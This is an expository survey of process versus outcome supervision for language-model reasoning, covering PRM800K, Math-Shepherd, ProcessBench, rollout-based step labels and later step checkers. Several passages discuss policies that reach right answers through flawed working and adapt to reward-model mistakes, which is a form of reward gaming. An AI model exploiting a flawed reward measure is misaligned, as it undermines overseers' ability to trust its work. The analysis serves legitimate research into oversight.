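Rewarding answers does favour valid working to some extent. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, analysed a common training method that samples a group of solutions to one problem and compares each solution's reward with the group's average. Let α be the probability of a right answer after valid working and β the probability after flawed working. If p is the current share of solutions with valid working and σ the standard deviation of the rewards, then in a large group the average credit is

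(1 − p)(α − β)/σ for valid working, and −p(α − β)/σ for flawed working.

Training therefore raises the share of valid working whenever α is greater than β. In school arithmetic, α is usually much greater. If they are equal, for example because dividing and striking out the sixes succeed equally often, both expressions are zero and the reward gives neither method an advantage.

Flawed working gets negative credit on average only because many flawed solutions reach the wrong answer. A flawed solution that ends in the right answer gets the same credit as a valid one in its group. Once every solution in the group has the right answer, they all match the average and receive no credit, so the remaining flaws go uncorrected. Similarly, in the runs that began with five examples, Uesato and colleagues' filter kept every solution with the right answer, including those with invalid steps, and the policy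 learned to imitate them.

Wen and colleagues saw the predicted pattern when they trained a 32-billion-parameter model on harder mathematics. The share of correct answers that were backed by valid reasoning rose from the first steps of training. After 180 steps, the model answered nearly all the easier training questions correctly, but a substantial fraction of its responses still contained flawed reasoning. The exact proportions are uncertain because a smaller language model judged the reasoning, with only some manual checks.

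Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *Local Coherence or Global Validity?*, also found that training on answers alone made a small model's GSM8K solutions more coherent from step to step. They warn that coherence is a weaker property than validity. Their automated judge classified only 57.8% of a human-annotated set correctly.

In the GSM8K experiments, a reward model that could already do arithmetic learned enough from final answers to come close to the annotators' step labels. Using the same answers directly as the reward left many more invalid steps when the policy had been given only five worked examples. The difference came from the reward model's existing ability to recognize correct steps, which the answer key could not provide.

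## The PRM800K dataset and what its labellers were asked to judge

Uesato and colleagues found that human step labels made little detectable difference on grade-school arithmetic, but they had only 1,560 annotated solutions for their step-trained reward model. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison with competition problems from MATH and far more labels. Their dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. A fine-tuned version of GPT-4 generated the solutions, and paid labellers marked the steps.

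### Five criteria in one label

Labellers marked each step positive, neutral or negative. A neutral step had to be correct, reasonable and appropriate in context, and any computation in it had to be easy to verify. A positive step had to meet the same conditions and also move the solution forward. Labellers marked a step negative if it failed any of the conditions for neutral.

The full instructions, which Lightman and colleagues published with the data, set a practical standard for each condition. A labeller should need no more than about thirty seconds to confirm a step. If checking it took pencil and paper, the step was badly explained and therefore negative, even if it was true. A sensible attempt could earn a positive mark even if it later led to a dead end, as long as the dead end was not obvious at the time.

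Outcomes could supply some of these judgements but not others.

| Criterion | Could outcomes supply it? |
|---|---|
| Correct | Usually, because a false statement tends to spoil the answer, but not when the answer comes out right anyway |
| Makes progress | Largely, because rollouts would succeed more often after the step |
| Reasonable | Partly, because rollouts expose dead ends but also count against a sensible attempt that fails |
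| Appropriate in context | Rarely, because an off-topic remark hardly changes the chance of a right answer |
| Easy to verify | No, because a correct leap leads to the right answer whether or not a reader can follow it |

One of the problems asks for the value of tan 100° + 4 sin 100°. GPT-4 solved it in 0.1% of attempts, and the successful solution that Lightman and colleagues print uses a long series of trigonometric identities to reach −√3. A solution that wrote down −√3 in its first line would also be correct, and almost any solver could finish from there. Labellers following the instructions would mark that line negative, because nobody could confirm it in thirty seconds.

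Ease of verification is the criterion that bears most directly on oversight, because people can supervise only work they can follow. But a negative label in PRM800K may mean that a step is false, unreasonable or merely hard to check. A reward model trained on these labels learns one score for all three faults, and no experiment in the paper isolates the effect of any one of them.

The marks for progress had little effect on the results. When scoring solutions, the researchers could count a neutral step as good or as bad. Counting it as good, which ignores progress, gave 78.2% on their main test, compared with 77.4% for counting it as bad, a difference of four problems out of 500.

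Progress mattered more in the first phase, when labellers helped to build the solutions. This phase produced about 5% of the data. At each point, labellers rated several alternative next steps and could write their own if all were negative. The solution then continued from a random positive step, or from a neutral one if none was positive. Many of these solutions got stuck in long runs of neutral steps that were reasonable but made no progress. In the second phase, labellers read complete solutions and stopped at the first negative step.

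### Which solutions the labellers saw

Lightman and colleagues showed labellers the correct final answer to each problem because it sometimes helped the labellers clear up their own misunderstandings. They withheld worked solutions to avoid biasing labellers towards one path. Uesato and colleagues' annotators, by contrast, could see a human solution.

Knowing the answer may also have made the labels match the outcomes more closely. A labeller who sees that a solution ends in the wrong answer knows that it contains a mistake, but has less reason to keep looking for one when the answer is right. The researchers admitted only labellers who agreed with the researchers' own labels on at least 75% of 30 trial questions, but they don't report how often labellers missed errors in solutions that reached the right answer.

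The choice of solutions probably mattered more. To get the most from each label, the researchers repeatedly trained a reward model on the labels collected so far and used it to rank new solutions. They then gave labellers the highest-scoring solutions with wrong answers. They reasoned that the reward model had to be mistaken about at least one step in each, so labelling that step would correct the model.

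Only 14.2% of solutions in the finished dataset end correctly, so most of the labels locate mistakes in solutions that an answer key had already rejected. The selection skipped false positives, where judging validity adds information that the answer key cannot provide.

In one example with a typical label, the problem is to find the greatest common factor of 20! and 200,000, which is 40,000. The third line of the solution states that 200,000 = 2⁵ × 10⁴, but 2⁵ × 10⁴ is 320,000, which the solution gives as its final answer. The labeller marked the third line negative. Rollouts could also have identified that line as wrong, because a solver continuing from it would reach 40,000 only by noticing the error.

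### The result on competition problems

Lightman and colleagues tested their reward models on 500 MATH problems held out of training. GPT-4 generated up to 1,860 solutions to each problem, and each reward model was used to select the solution it scored highest. The solution selected with the step-trained model had the right answer on 78.2% of problems, compared with 72.4% for the outcome-trained model. Choosing the most common answer, without a reward model, was correct on 69.6%.

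The step-trained model's advantage grew with the number of solutions to choose from. On the easiest fifth of the problems, the outcome-trained model did slightly worse as the number rose, because a larger pool contained more wrong solutions that it scored highly. The step-trained model did not show this decline. On 234 questions from recent examinations in calculus, chemistry, physics and competition mathematics, the step-trained model got 72.9% right, compared with 63.8% for the outcome-trained model and 61.3% for majority voting.

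These scores don't show which property of the step labels helped, because the two reward models learned from different solutions. The outcome-trained model learned from 100 randomly drawn solutions to each problem, roughly ten times as much data as the step-trained model, which learned from solutions selected for labelling. Because its labels came from the answer key, the outcome-trained model also learned to give high scores to solutions that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning.

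### Separating error location from false positives

A second experiment separated these influences. Having people label the same solutions in several ways would have cost too much, so Lightman and colleagues used their large step-trained model as the labeller. They used its labels to train much smaller reward models, which had been pretrained with about 200 times less compute.

A small policy wrote between 1 and 200 solutions to each problem. The researchers then labelled identical sets of solutions in three ways:

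- Step labels came from the large model and stopped at the first step to which it gave more than a 20% chance of being negative.
- Whole-solution labels also came from the large model, which passed a solution only if it passed every step.
- Answer checks compared the final answer with the key.

The table shows how the labels differ on three made-up solutions, assuming that the large model judges every step correctly.

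| Solution | Step labels | Whole-solution label | Answer check |
|---|---|---|---|
| All steps valid, right answer | All correct | Correct | Correct |
| Mistake in the third step, wrong answer | Correct, correct, incorrect | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| Sixes struck out of 16/64 in the second step, right answer | Correct, incorrect | Incorrect | Correct |

Step labels and whole-solution labels come from the same judge, so the same solutions count as sound under both, but only the step labels show where an unsound solution goes wrong. The difference in performance between reward models trained on the two kinds of label therefore measures the value of locating the error, or credit assignment. It may also include a small effect of scoring, since a step-trained model scores a solution by multiplying its predictions for all the steps, while an outcome-trained model uses only its last prediction.

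Whole-solution labels and answer checks each give a solution a single mark, but they differ on false positives, which are solutions that reach the right answer through flawed working. Comparing reward models trained on each kind of label shows how much it helps to identify these solutions.

This second comparison is harder to interpret because the large model also passes some solutions with wrong answers. One problem asks how likely two bags are to match again after Alice moves a random ball from her bag to Bob's and Bob moves one back. A printed solution counts five ways for them to match and overlooks that Bob has two balls of the right colour to choose from. The large model accepted this solution, but a check against an answer key would have rejected it. The measured benefit is the gain from rejecting false positives minus the harm from errors like this one.

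In best-of-500 selection, step labels gave the best results at every training set size, and whole-solution labels did better than answer checks. Lightman and colleagues plotted the scores as curves but did not tabulate them. They call the advantage of step labels significant and that of whole-solution labels over answer checks noticeable. On the same curves, a few step labels performed about as well as many outcome labels, which may explain why Uesato and colleagues found a near tie.

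An experimenter could usually locate an error from outcomes alone, by running enough rollouts from each step to see where the chance of a right answer drops. The step labels gave the location directly, which in practice avoids a lot of computation.

A right answer is a false positive if it was reached by flawed working. The outcome doesn't reveal this, so a label that identifies false positives adds information. This information led to more right answers, probably because a reward model taught to approve of flawed working will also choose it on other problems, where it more often leads to a wrong answer. Labels that ruled out an invalid method would not have raised any score in this experiment if the method always gave the right answer.

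The researchers consider whole-solution labels the more relevant baseline for outcome supervision because they think MATH probably exaggerates the problem of false positives, though they invite readers to judge for themselves. That baseline suits a study of credit assignment but not the question of what step labels add to outcomes, because the large model had to read the working to produce its whole-solution labels. Of the three signals, only answer checking depends on the final result alone.

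### The claim of a negative alignment tax

An alignment tax is the performance lost by using a safer method. Lightman and colleagues concluded that process supervision has a negative alignment tax, meaning that it is both safer and better at the task. They hoped this would encourage developers to adopt it. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), repeated the claim but added "at least in the math domain".

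The experiments tested only one of the claim's two parts, showing that step labels produced a reward model that picked more right answers. The other part, that process supervision is safer, rests on the argument that rewarding reasoning people endorse should make a model's working easier to interpret and less likely to exploit a flawed measure of success. A reader on the forum LessWrong raised this objection under a post also titled *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision*, writing that the results concern capabilities and touch on safety only by analogy.

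The main test also could not have shown an improvement in the validity of the reasoning alone, because it graded the chosen solutions only by their final answers. Uesato and colleagues had asked people to look for invalid steps in solutions with correct answers. Lightman and colleagues did not run this check on the solutions that produced the 78.2% score, and one of the examples in their paper includes a strange justification that the reward model accepted.

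"Let's Verify Step by Step" used the step labels only to train a reward model and did not train a policy with that model's rewards, although OpenAI's announcement opens by saying that the company had trained a model by rewarding each correct step of reasoning. A policy in training adapts to whatever the reward model scores highly, including its mistakes. The paper used the reward model to pick among finished solutions, which does not test for this adaptation.

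Whole-solution labels outperformed answer checks, and this is the evidence most relevant to safety because the labels withheld approval from solutions that answer checks would have rewarded. In mathematics this raised accuracy, since flawed methods tend to fail on other problems. Where a forbidden method works better than any permitted one, a label that rules it out must lower measured success, so the alignment tax is positive. The MATH result therefore gives little guidance about such cases. Lightman and colleagues say it is unknown how far their results extend beyond mathematics.

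### Policies trained on step rewards in 2026

Later experiments used step rewards to train the policy itself, though most reinforcement learning for reasoning still uses outcome rewards. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) note in *Save the Good Prefix* that outcome rewards give no credit for correct steps in partly successful solutions, but that step-trained reward models often produce noisy scores.

Palandye and colleagues rewarded a small policy for calculations that matched a worked solution, and they also tried mixtures of step and outcome rewards. PRM800K's designers withheld this kind of reference solution from labellers. Rewarding only matches gives no credit for a correct calculation that takes a different route.

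| Weight on steps / on the final answer | Right answers, 1,319 problems | Valid working, 45 problems |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 33.1% | 56% |
| 0 / 1 | 53.8% | 40% |
| 0.1 / 0.9 | 49.3% | Not reported |
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 57.4% | Not reported |
| 0.9 / 0.1 | 61.1% | 60% |
| 1 / 0 | 63.7% | 22% |

Giving the final answer a tenth of the weight raised the share of valid working from 22% to 60% and lowered the share of right answers by 2.6 percentage points. Length may explain this. The policy rewarded only for steps strayed furthest from the number of steps in the worked solutions, despite a penalty for very long solutions, and its working often contradicted itself. However, each row comes from a single training run, and on 45 problems the change from 22% to 60% is only 17 solutions. The figures are better evidence that accuracy and validity can move in opposite directions than that any particular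 mixture is best.

Qiu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding the Scientific Process*, studied agents that analyse data by writing and running code. Step-trained reward models made for mathematics transferred poorly to this work. On DABStep, a set of data-analysis tasks, a mathematical reward model with 72 billion parameters picked the right answer from 16 attempts 29.1% of the time, while majority voting reached 38.0%. These models often penalized harmless exploration, such as guessing a column name and correcting it after an error message. They also missed silent errors, where the code runs but does the wrong thing. In one case, the program finished normally and the agent reported that it had drawn a 5.5-kilometre risk zone on a map of deforestation, but the map did not show the zone.

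The researchers trained their own reward model, DataPRM, which can run code to check a step. It picked the right answer 40.9% of the time in the same test. A language model assigned its training labels, using error categories that human experts had checked. A sound step that advances the solution gets 1, a mistake that the agent can correct gets 0.5, and one it cannot recover from gets 0. Like PRM800K's labels, these judge both the step and what can follow it. In 100 manual checks, people agreed with the language model's labels 86% of the time.

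To train a policy with 7 billion parameters, Qiu and colleagues gave half the weight to the outcome and half to the average step score. If DataPRM's score for the last step disagreed with the outcome, the outcome replaced it. Suppose an attempt has four steps, and DataPRM gives each of the first three a score of 0. A right answer then earns

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (0 + 0 + 0 + 1)/4 = 0.625.

An attempt with three perfect steps and a wrong answer earns

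0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (1 + 1 + 1 + 0)/4 = 0.375.

Under this formula, any right answer gets a higher reward than any wrong answer with the same number of steps, and the step scores rank attempts with the same outcome. Over many attempts, though, a policy that is right less often can get a higher average reward if its steps score better. A policy with three perfect steps that is right half the time averages about 0.69, while one with three bad steps that is right 90% of the time averages about 0.56, because its wrong answers get no reward. How far training gives up right answers for approved steps therefore depends on the weight and on the accuracy of the labels.

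The policy trained on the combined reward answered 78.7% of questions correctly on DABench and 64.8% on TableBench, two other collections of data-analysis questions, and did better on both than a policy trained on outcomes alone. The outcome-trained policy's choices became less varied, and its reward stopped rising after about 200 training steps, while the policy with step rewards continued to improve. Qiu and colleagues attribute this to more thorough exploration, which helps learning but does not require labels that carry information beyond outcomes. They graded the trained policies on their answers, so the experiment does not show whether the steps became sounder.

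## Labels from rollouts compared with labels from people

Rollouts can label steps without paid labellers like those who marked PRM800K, as long as the answer to the problem is known. They estimate success probability, so their value as a substitute for human judgement depends on how often valid steps have a low success probability or invalid steps have a high one.

### From eight continuations to a label

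Math-Shepherd, the method of Wang and colleagues, starts from a problem with a known answer and a written solution. It cuts the solution after one step and gives the problem and the steps so far to a solver, which writes N continuations. A program compares each final answer with the key. The step then gets one of two kinds of label:

hard label = 1 if at least one continuation reaches the right answer, and 0 otherwise

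soft label = (number of continuations that reach the right answer) / N

The procedure then moves the cut to the next step and repeats. With eight continuations per step, a ten-step solution costs 80 continuations.

Suppose the problem is to add the whole numbers from 1 to 20, which gives 210. One solution pairs the numbers but miscounts the pairs. Another begins with the less familiar idea that the sum equals the number of ways to choose two people from 21. The first person can pair with 20 others, the second with 19 more, and so on. The counts below are made up.

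| Step under test | Valid? | Right answers out of 8 | Hard label | Soft label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First solution: 1 + 20, 2 + 19 and so on each make 21 | Yes | 7 | 1 | 0.875 |
| First solution: there are 20 such pairs | No | 2 | 1 | 0.25 |
| First solution: so the sum is 20 × 21 = 420 | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second solution: the sum is the number of ways to choose 2 people from 21 | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |

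The false count gets a hard label of 1 because the solver notices in two continuations that 20 numbers make only 10 pairs. The hard labels therefore put the error one step too late. The second solution opens with a valid step, since 21 × 20 / 2 is 210, but the solver forgets to halve the product and fails every time. The soft labels distinguish the false count from the correct step before it, but they still rank it above the second solution's valid opening.

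Wang and colleagues labelled about 170,000 solutions to GSM8K problems and 270,000 to MATH problems in this way, using eight continuations from a 7-billion-parameter solver. They trained on the hard labels for convenience and found no substantial difference in performance with soft ones.

To check the labels, they marked 160 GSM8K steps by hand. With a 70-billion-parameter solver and four continuations per step, the hard labels agreed with the hand marking on 86% of steps. Agreement fell when they sampled more continuations, which they attribute to false positives. A hard label counts a step as correct if at least one continuation succeeds, so more sampling gives the solver more chances to repair an error. If it repairs a certain error 5% of the time, the chance of at least one success is 19% with four continuations, 34% with eight and 96% with 64. Extra sampling makes the soft label a better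 estimate of success probability, but it makes the hard label depend more on whether the solver can repair the error at all.

The rollout labels improved accuracy even though they use only the answer key and the solver's attempts. In one test, a 70-billion-parameter policy generated 256 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems. The reward model trained on rollout labels picked a right answer 44.5% of the time, compared with 40.4% for an outcome-trained reward model and 39.4% for majority voting. In reinforcement learning, step rewards raised a 7-billion-parameter policy from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH, while an outcome-trained reward model raised it to 31.3%.

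Wang and colleagues also report that a model trained on their labels was better at picking right answers on MATH than one trained on PRM800K. They give two reasons, neither of which concerns the quality of human judgement. Their dataset was four times larger, and PRM800K's labellers had marked solutions by GPT-4, which differ from those of the open models in the test.

### A test for finding the faulty step

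Zheng and colleagues built ProcessBench to measure directly whether a reward model can identify which step is wrong, which best-of-N selection does not reveal. The benchmark contains 3,400 solutions, 400 to GSM8K problems and 1,000 each to problems from MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. The model under test has to find the first faulty step or indicate that there is none.

The reference marks come from people with doctoral-level training in mathematics. They hesitated over the harder problems, so Zheng and colleagues gave them reference solutions. Three experts read each solution, and up to two more did so if the first three disagreed. The researchers kept a solution only if three experts gave the same verdict, and discarded about 30% of the solutions. Among the faulty solutions they kept, the first three experts had agreed on 66.7% of those from GSM8K but only 47.8% of those from Omni-MATH.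 Human labels of validity contain errors too, although those errors do not depend on which solver continues from the step.

For each collection, the researchers chose equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong answers. Among solutions with right answers, the share containing a faulty step rose from 3.5% on GSM8K to 51.8% on Omni-MATH. Each of these solutions violates the axiom that an incorrect step makes the answer wrong.

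These are 2024 figures for open models of the Qwen and LLaMA families. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues hand-checked right answers from one newer model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, and again found process errors in a substantial percentage, with more on harder problems. The 2025 rates for reasoning models such as GPT-5-thinking show that the problem persists, but they come from specially selected questions, so we can't use them to tell whether it has become rarer.

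ProcessBench reports an F1 score, the harmonic mean of two percentages. If a model finds the exact first error in a% of the faulty solutions and passes b% of the sound ones, its F1 is 2ab/(a + b). A model scores zero if it passes every solution or reports an error in every solution.

### Three sources of labels on two tests

Zhang and colleagues trained three 7-billion-parameter reward models from the same starting point. The first learned from rollout labels on 860,000 solutions, with eight continuations per step. The second learned from labels that a general 72-billion-parameter language model assigned to every step of the same solutions. The third learned from the human labels in PRM800K, about 264,000 samples after overlaps with the test problems were removed.

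In the best-of-8 test, each reward model chose among eight solutions to every problem in seven collections.

| Source of labels | Samples | Best-of-8, right answers | ProcessBench, average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Model judge | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The two tests give opposite rankings. The human labels gave the best results at finding faulty steps, with less than a third of the data. They covered only MATH problems, but the advantage carried over to harder ones.

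The best-of-8 scores differ by only one percentage point from highest to lowest, which is too small to support a strong conclusion, and about two-thirds of that gap comes from one collection, Minerva Math. Majority voting, which needs no reward model, scored 66.2%, higher than any of the three reward models. At least one of the eight solutions was right for 74.7% of problems, so every method failed to pick a right answer on many problems where one was available.

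The ProcessBench differences are much larger, and they vary with problem difficulty. The next table shows each collection's F1 and the share of right answers that had a faulty step.

| Collection | Right answers with a faulty step (2024) | F1, rollouts | F1, model judge | F1, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 3.5% | 74.0 | 60.9 | 68.2 |
| MATH | 18.8% | 47.3 | 49.5 | 62.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 32.2% | 19.4 | 39.4 | 50.7 |
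| Omni-MATH | 51.8% | 19.8 | 36.1 | 44.3 |

Rollout labels did best on grade-school problems, where correct answers nearly always come from sound reasoning, and worst on the two hardest problem sets, where they often do not. Difficulty could also produce this pattern in other ways, since solvers fail more often on hard problems even when they continue from a sound step.

The two halves of the F1 score suggest that both faults were present. On OlympiadBench, the rollout-trained reward model found the first error in only 12.7% of the flawed solutions and passed only 41.3% of the error-free ones, whereas the judge-trained model passed 97.1% of the error-free ones. A reward model that had learned to predict success would behave like this on hard problems, because attempts that start correctly still often fail.

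The comparison with the model judge is the fairest, because both sets of labels cover the same solutions. PRM800K differs in its problems, solutions and size as well as in who labelled it. The differences in problems and solutions may explain part of its lead, though its smaller size should have been a disadvantage.

### Why the order reverses

Best-of-8 gives credit for the final answer alone. Suppose only one of eight solutions to a problem has the right answer, but it contains an invalid step. A reward model that detects the step gives that solution a low score and may choose one with a wrong answer whose mistake it missed. A reward model that overlooks the step can choose the right answer and get credit for it. Zhang and colleagues argue that tolerating flawed working inflates best-of-N scores in this way, and that a model that judges steps well can do worse on this test because it detects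 invalid steps.

They measured that tolerance on the 521 ProcessBench solutions that have a right answer but contain a faulty step. A reward model trained on PRM800K identified the faulty step in 38.2% of cases, averaged over the four collections. A model with the same starting point but trained on Wang and colleagues' published rollout labels identified it in 3.8%.

Tolerance cannot be the whole explanation, however. The reward model that caught only 3.8% of these faults averaged 64.3% on best-of-8, slightly below the 64.9% of the one trained on human labels. Zhang and colleagues' final 7-billion-parameter reward model caught 53.9% and scored 67.6% on best-of-8, beating majority voting. Catching faults and selecting right answers can therefore improve together. The reversal among the three sources of labels shows that best-of-8 is a poor measure of whether a reward model can judge steps,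 but it does not show that judging steps well leads to fewer right answers.

The best rule for combining step scores also depends on where the labels came from. In the best-of-8 comparison, Zhang and colleagues multiplied the scores of all the steps, which makes sense if each score is the probability that one step is correct. Scores learned from rollouts measure something else. They already account for later errors, so multiplying them counts the same risk several times. Because of this difference, the rollout-trained reward models did significantly better when the researchers used only the last step's score, while those trained on judge or human labels did worse.

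A success estimate at the last step is close to a check of the final answer. Four publicly released reward models, including Wang and colleagues', gave a solution's last step the lowest score more than 40% of the time. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that such models have shifted from judging the process to judging the outcome. On ProcessBench, an outcome-trained reward model with 72 billion parameters got an average F1 of 38.9, almost the same as the smaller model trained on rollout labels.

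### What consensus filtering throws away

Zhang and colleagues then combined rollouts with the model judge. They kept a solution only if both methods placed the first error at the same step, which left about 40% of the 860,000 solutions. A reward model trained on these did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on all the judge's labels, and much better than one trained on all the rollout labels.

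So few solutions survived because the filter requires an exact match, and the two methods can disagree in several ways. In the first solution to the sum from 1 to 20, an accurate judge marks the false count of the pairs as wrong, but the hard labels mark the line after it. In the solution that begins by choosing two people from 21, the judge marks the opening step as correct, but the labels from rollouts mark it as incorrect. The filter would discard both solutions. The judge's own mistakes cause further mismatches.

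The filter thus removes many of the solutions in which validity and success probability differ. Rollouts alone could have produced the remaining labels, but a person or model had to read the steps to decide which labels to keep. The remaining data contain few examples of valid steps from which a solver cannot reach the correct answer, or of errors that the solver later corrects. A reward model trained on these data has to generalize to those cases from other examples.

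Before filtering, hard and soft rollout labels performed about equally on 3 million solutions. After filtering cut these to 1.5 million, hard labels were clearly better on both tests. Zhang and colleagues reason that a step is either correct or incorrect, so a soft label of 0.6 on a correct step blurs the distinction the reward model has to learn.

They also tried stricter hard labels on the unfiltered data, requiring more of the eight continuations to succeed before a step counted as correct. Results on both tests worsened as the requirement rose. A stricter rule catches more errors that the solver later repairs, but it also rejects more sound steps from which the solver seldom reaches the right answer. The second effect evidently did more damage in this experiment.

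### Treating the gap as noise

One reading of these results is that a rollout label is an error-prone estimate of a step's validity, and that the task is to find the sources of error and remove them. In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) state the premise behind this reading, which is that a step's correctness is a property of the reasoning and should not change with the solver.

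In *SCAN*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) ran four open solvers on ProcessBench, with eight continuations per step, and compared the first error according to the rollouts with the one that experts had marked. Rollouts put the error too early mainly on questions that the solver rarely answers correctly, because it fails even from sound steps. They put it too late when the solver corrects the first mistake but not later ones. For the stronger Qwen solver, these late placements were concentrated on questions that it usually gets right.

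Ding and colleagues correct each label by dividing the solver's success rate after the step by its success rate from the bare question. If a strong solver succeeds 80% of the time from the question and 40% after a certain step, the step's label is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. A weaker solver with rates of 40% and 20% gives the same label, so the correction removes some of the dependence on the solver. They cap labels at 1. They used these graded labels only near the located error, where rollouts tend to be off by a step or two, and used hard labels on the earlier steps.

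They also restricted the training data to questions that the solver usually answers correctly. With these changes, ProcessBench F1 rose from 19.9 to 59.1, above the 56.5 that Zhang and colleagues obtained by training on PRM800K. No person or stronger model had judged any step. Carefully chosen outcome data can therefore train a reward model to find faulty steps in mathematics about as well as PRM800K can.

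However, the method can miss flawed steps. When a solution to one of the easier questions ends in the right answer, Ding and colleagues accept all its steps as correct without running rollouts, because they found few hidden errors among such solutions. The digit-striking solver always succeeds on 16/64, so its solution would enter the training data with the invalid step labeled correct.

Sun, Du and colleagues (2025), in *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model*, used a similar ratio. On 1,000 steps from PRM800K, they found that some steps people had marked wrong still had at least one successful continuation. They therefore called a step correct only if the estimated chance of success after it was more than half the chance before the first step. This rule would mark many repaired errors as wrong, including the false count of pairs.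 The chance of success after that step is 0.25, so the ratio is at most 0.5 if the solver starts with at least an even chance. The rule would not catch the struck-out sixes, because that step raises the dividing solver's chance from 0.9 to 1, a ratio of 1.11.

Xie and colleagues used a language model to check every successful continuation for a later step that explicitly corrects the step under test. If there is one, the continuation counts as a failure for the step under test. In the sum from 1 to 20, both successes after the false count would become failures, and the hard label for that step would change from 1 to 0.

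Next, they trained a reward model on the corrected labels. Wherever the model's score differed from a label by more than a set margin, they replaced the label with the score. They then began training again with the revised labels. Average F1 on ProcessBench rose from 30.4 with raw rollout labels to 44.3 after the first correction and 57.4 after the revisions.

In one of their examples, a solution for the prime factors of 10101 includes a step that treats 481 as prime, although 481 = 13 × 37. The reward model trained on raw labels gave this step 89 out of 100, and the final model gave it 36. In another example, the score for correctly converting 212 from base three to 23 rose from 40 to 89.

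Cleaning the labels also raised the average share of right answers across four collections from 71.5% to 75.9% when there were eight solutions to choose from, although majority voting already reached 75.8%. Cleaning therefore improved both scores that had diverged in Zhang and colleagues' comparison.

The filter for repaired errors adds information that a list of right and wrong answers does not contain, because the language model has to detect in the continuation that the solver has retracted an earlier claim. But the filter relies on these retractions, so it cannot catch an error in a step that the solver never retracts.

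### Treating the gap as two quantities

The other reading is that rollouts measure success probability reasonably well, and the mistake is calling the result validity. On this reading, neither quantity needs to be converted into the other. *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model called BiRM with two separate outputs. One is trained on labels from the language model DeepSeek-V3 to predict whether each step is correct. The other predicts success and can learn from rollouts.

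They took the idea from A*, a search method that ranks a partial route by the cost so far plus the estimated cost still to come. For a partial solution, BiRM's score is

correctness of the steps so far + β × estimated success probability,

where β sets the weight on success. It has the same form as the combined score p + wv, with the adjustable weight on the other term.

In a test of error detection, a reward model trained on correctness did better on early steps, while one trained on success did better on late steps. BiRM did better than both throughout. Late in a solution, the solver has few steps left in which to repair an error or make a new one, so the probability of success depends more on what is already written.

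Chen and colleagues also tested selection among 512 solutions generated by a 7-billion-parameter policy. On 500 MATH problems, selecting with BiRM gave the right answer 63.4% of the time, compared with 58.4% for correctness alone and 60.4% for a reward model trained with the Math-Shepherd method. On GSM8K, the gain over correctness alone was only 0.3 points. Like most selection tests, this one measured only how often the selected answer was right.

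*Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) fits this reading only in part. It defines a step's quality as success probability and does not model validity. Noise here means the chance variation in a finite sample, where a count of 12 successes in 16 continuations might have been 10 or 14 if sampled again. The paper's reward model predicts a distribution over the success probability, with a mean and a concentration that indicates how close the probability should be to the mean.

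In best-of-16 selection, using the concentration to discount uncertain scores raised average accuracy by 1.3 to 3.4 percentage points, depending on the underlying model. Stopping early when the leading solution was reliably ahead reduced the amount of generated text by up to a third. Neither method makes an invalid step easier to spot. Unlimited continuations would remove the uncertainty, but the false count of pairs would still have a success probability of about a quarter.

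### What happens as solvers improve

The two readings lead to different expectations for stronger solvers. Suppose three solvers differ in how often they finish from a sound step and how often they recover from a faulty one. With eight continuations, the hard labels are wrong at the following rates.

| Solver (made-up figures) | Succeeds from a sound step | Succeeds from a faulty step | Sound step labelled 0 | Faulty step labelled 1 |
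|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 10% | 1% | 43% | 8% |
| Middling | 50% | 5% | 0.4% | 34% |
| Strong | 95% | 40% | Almost never | 98% |

Improving the solver removes one kind of mistake but creates the other. Soft labels distinguish the two steps for longer than hard labels do, since 0.95 and 0.4 are still far apart. But a solver that recovered from every error would succeed equally often from both steps, so their soft labels would also be the same.

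If rollout labels are noisy measurements of a step's validity, better solvers still help. They reach the right answer from sound steps more often, and filters can remove successes in which the solver repaired a faulty step, so the filtered labels should match validity more closely. If success probability and validity are instead two different quantities, success probability will become a weaker guide to validity as solvers improve, and a person or program will have to examine each step to label its validity.

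The evidence so far is mixed on whether larger solvers give better labels. Wang and colleagues found in 2023 that they did on GSM8K, but Xie and colleagues found little benefit from size when they compared hard labels with human ones on part of PRM800K. As general-purpose Qwen2.5 solvers grew from 7 to 32 billion parameters, agreement with the human labels rose only from 61.0% to 63.1%. A mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters reached 65.5%. Filtering out repaired errors improved the labels from every solver, which supports the noise reading for repairs.

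Invalid steps that need no repair are harder to explain on that reading. Striking the sixes out of 16/64 is invalid but gives the correct value, 1/4. The solver then has nothing to retract, so a filter for corrections leaves the label at 1. A stronger solver would not change the label either, since it would only reach the same answer more reliably.

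## Recent step checkers that never see a step label

A language model can read a solution to look for invalid steps that rollouts miss, and it may not need step labels to learn how. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* introduces TIPS (Thinking-Induced Process Supervision), which trains a model to judge whole solutions and then uses the verdicts on individual steps that the model writes along the way. The best version has 4 billion parameters and was trained on 3,200 solutions labeled only for whether their final answers were correct. On ProcessBench, where checkers look for the first error that experts marked, it averages an F1 of 85.2, compared with 56.5 for the reward model that Zhang and colleagues trained on the human step labels in PRM800K. This is the strongest evidence that outcomes are enough to train a judge of steps.

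### Rewarding only the final verdict

The model receives a problem and a solution split into numbered paragraphs. It writes out its reasoning, marks each paragraph 1 or 0, and ends with a verdict on whether the final answer is correct. The reward is 1 if that verdict is right and 0 otherwise, and nothing in training checks the paragraph marks.

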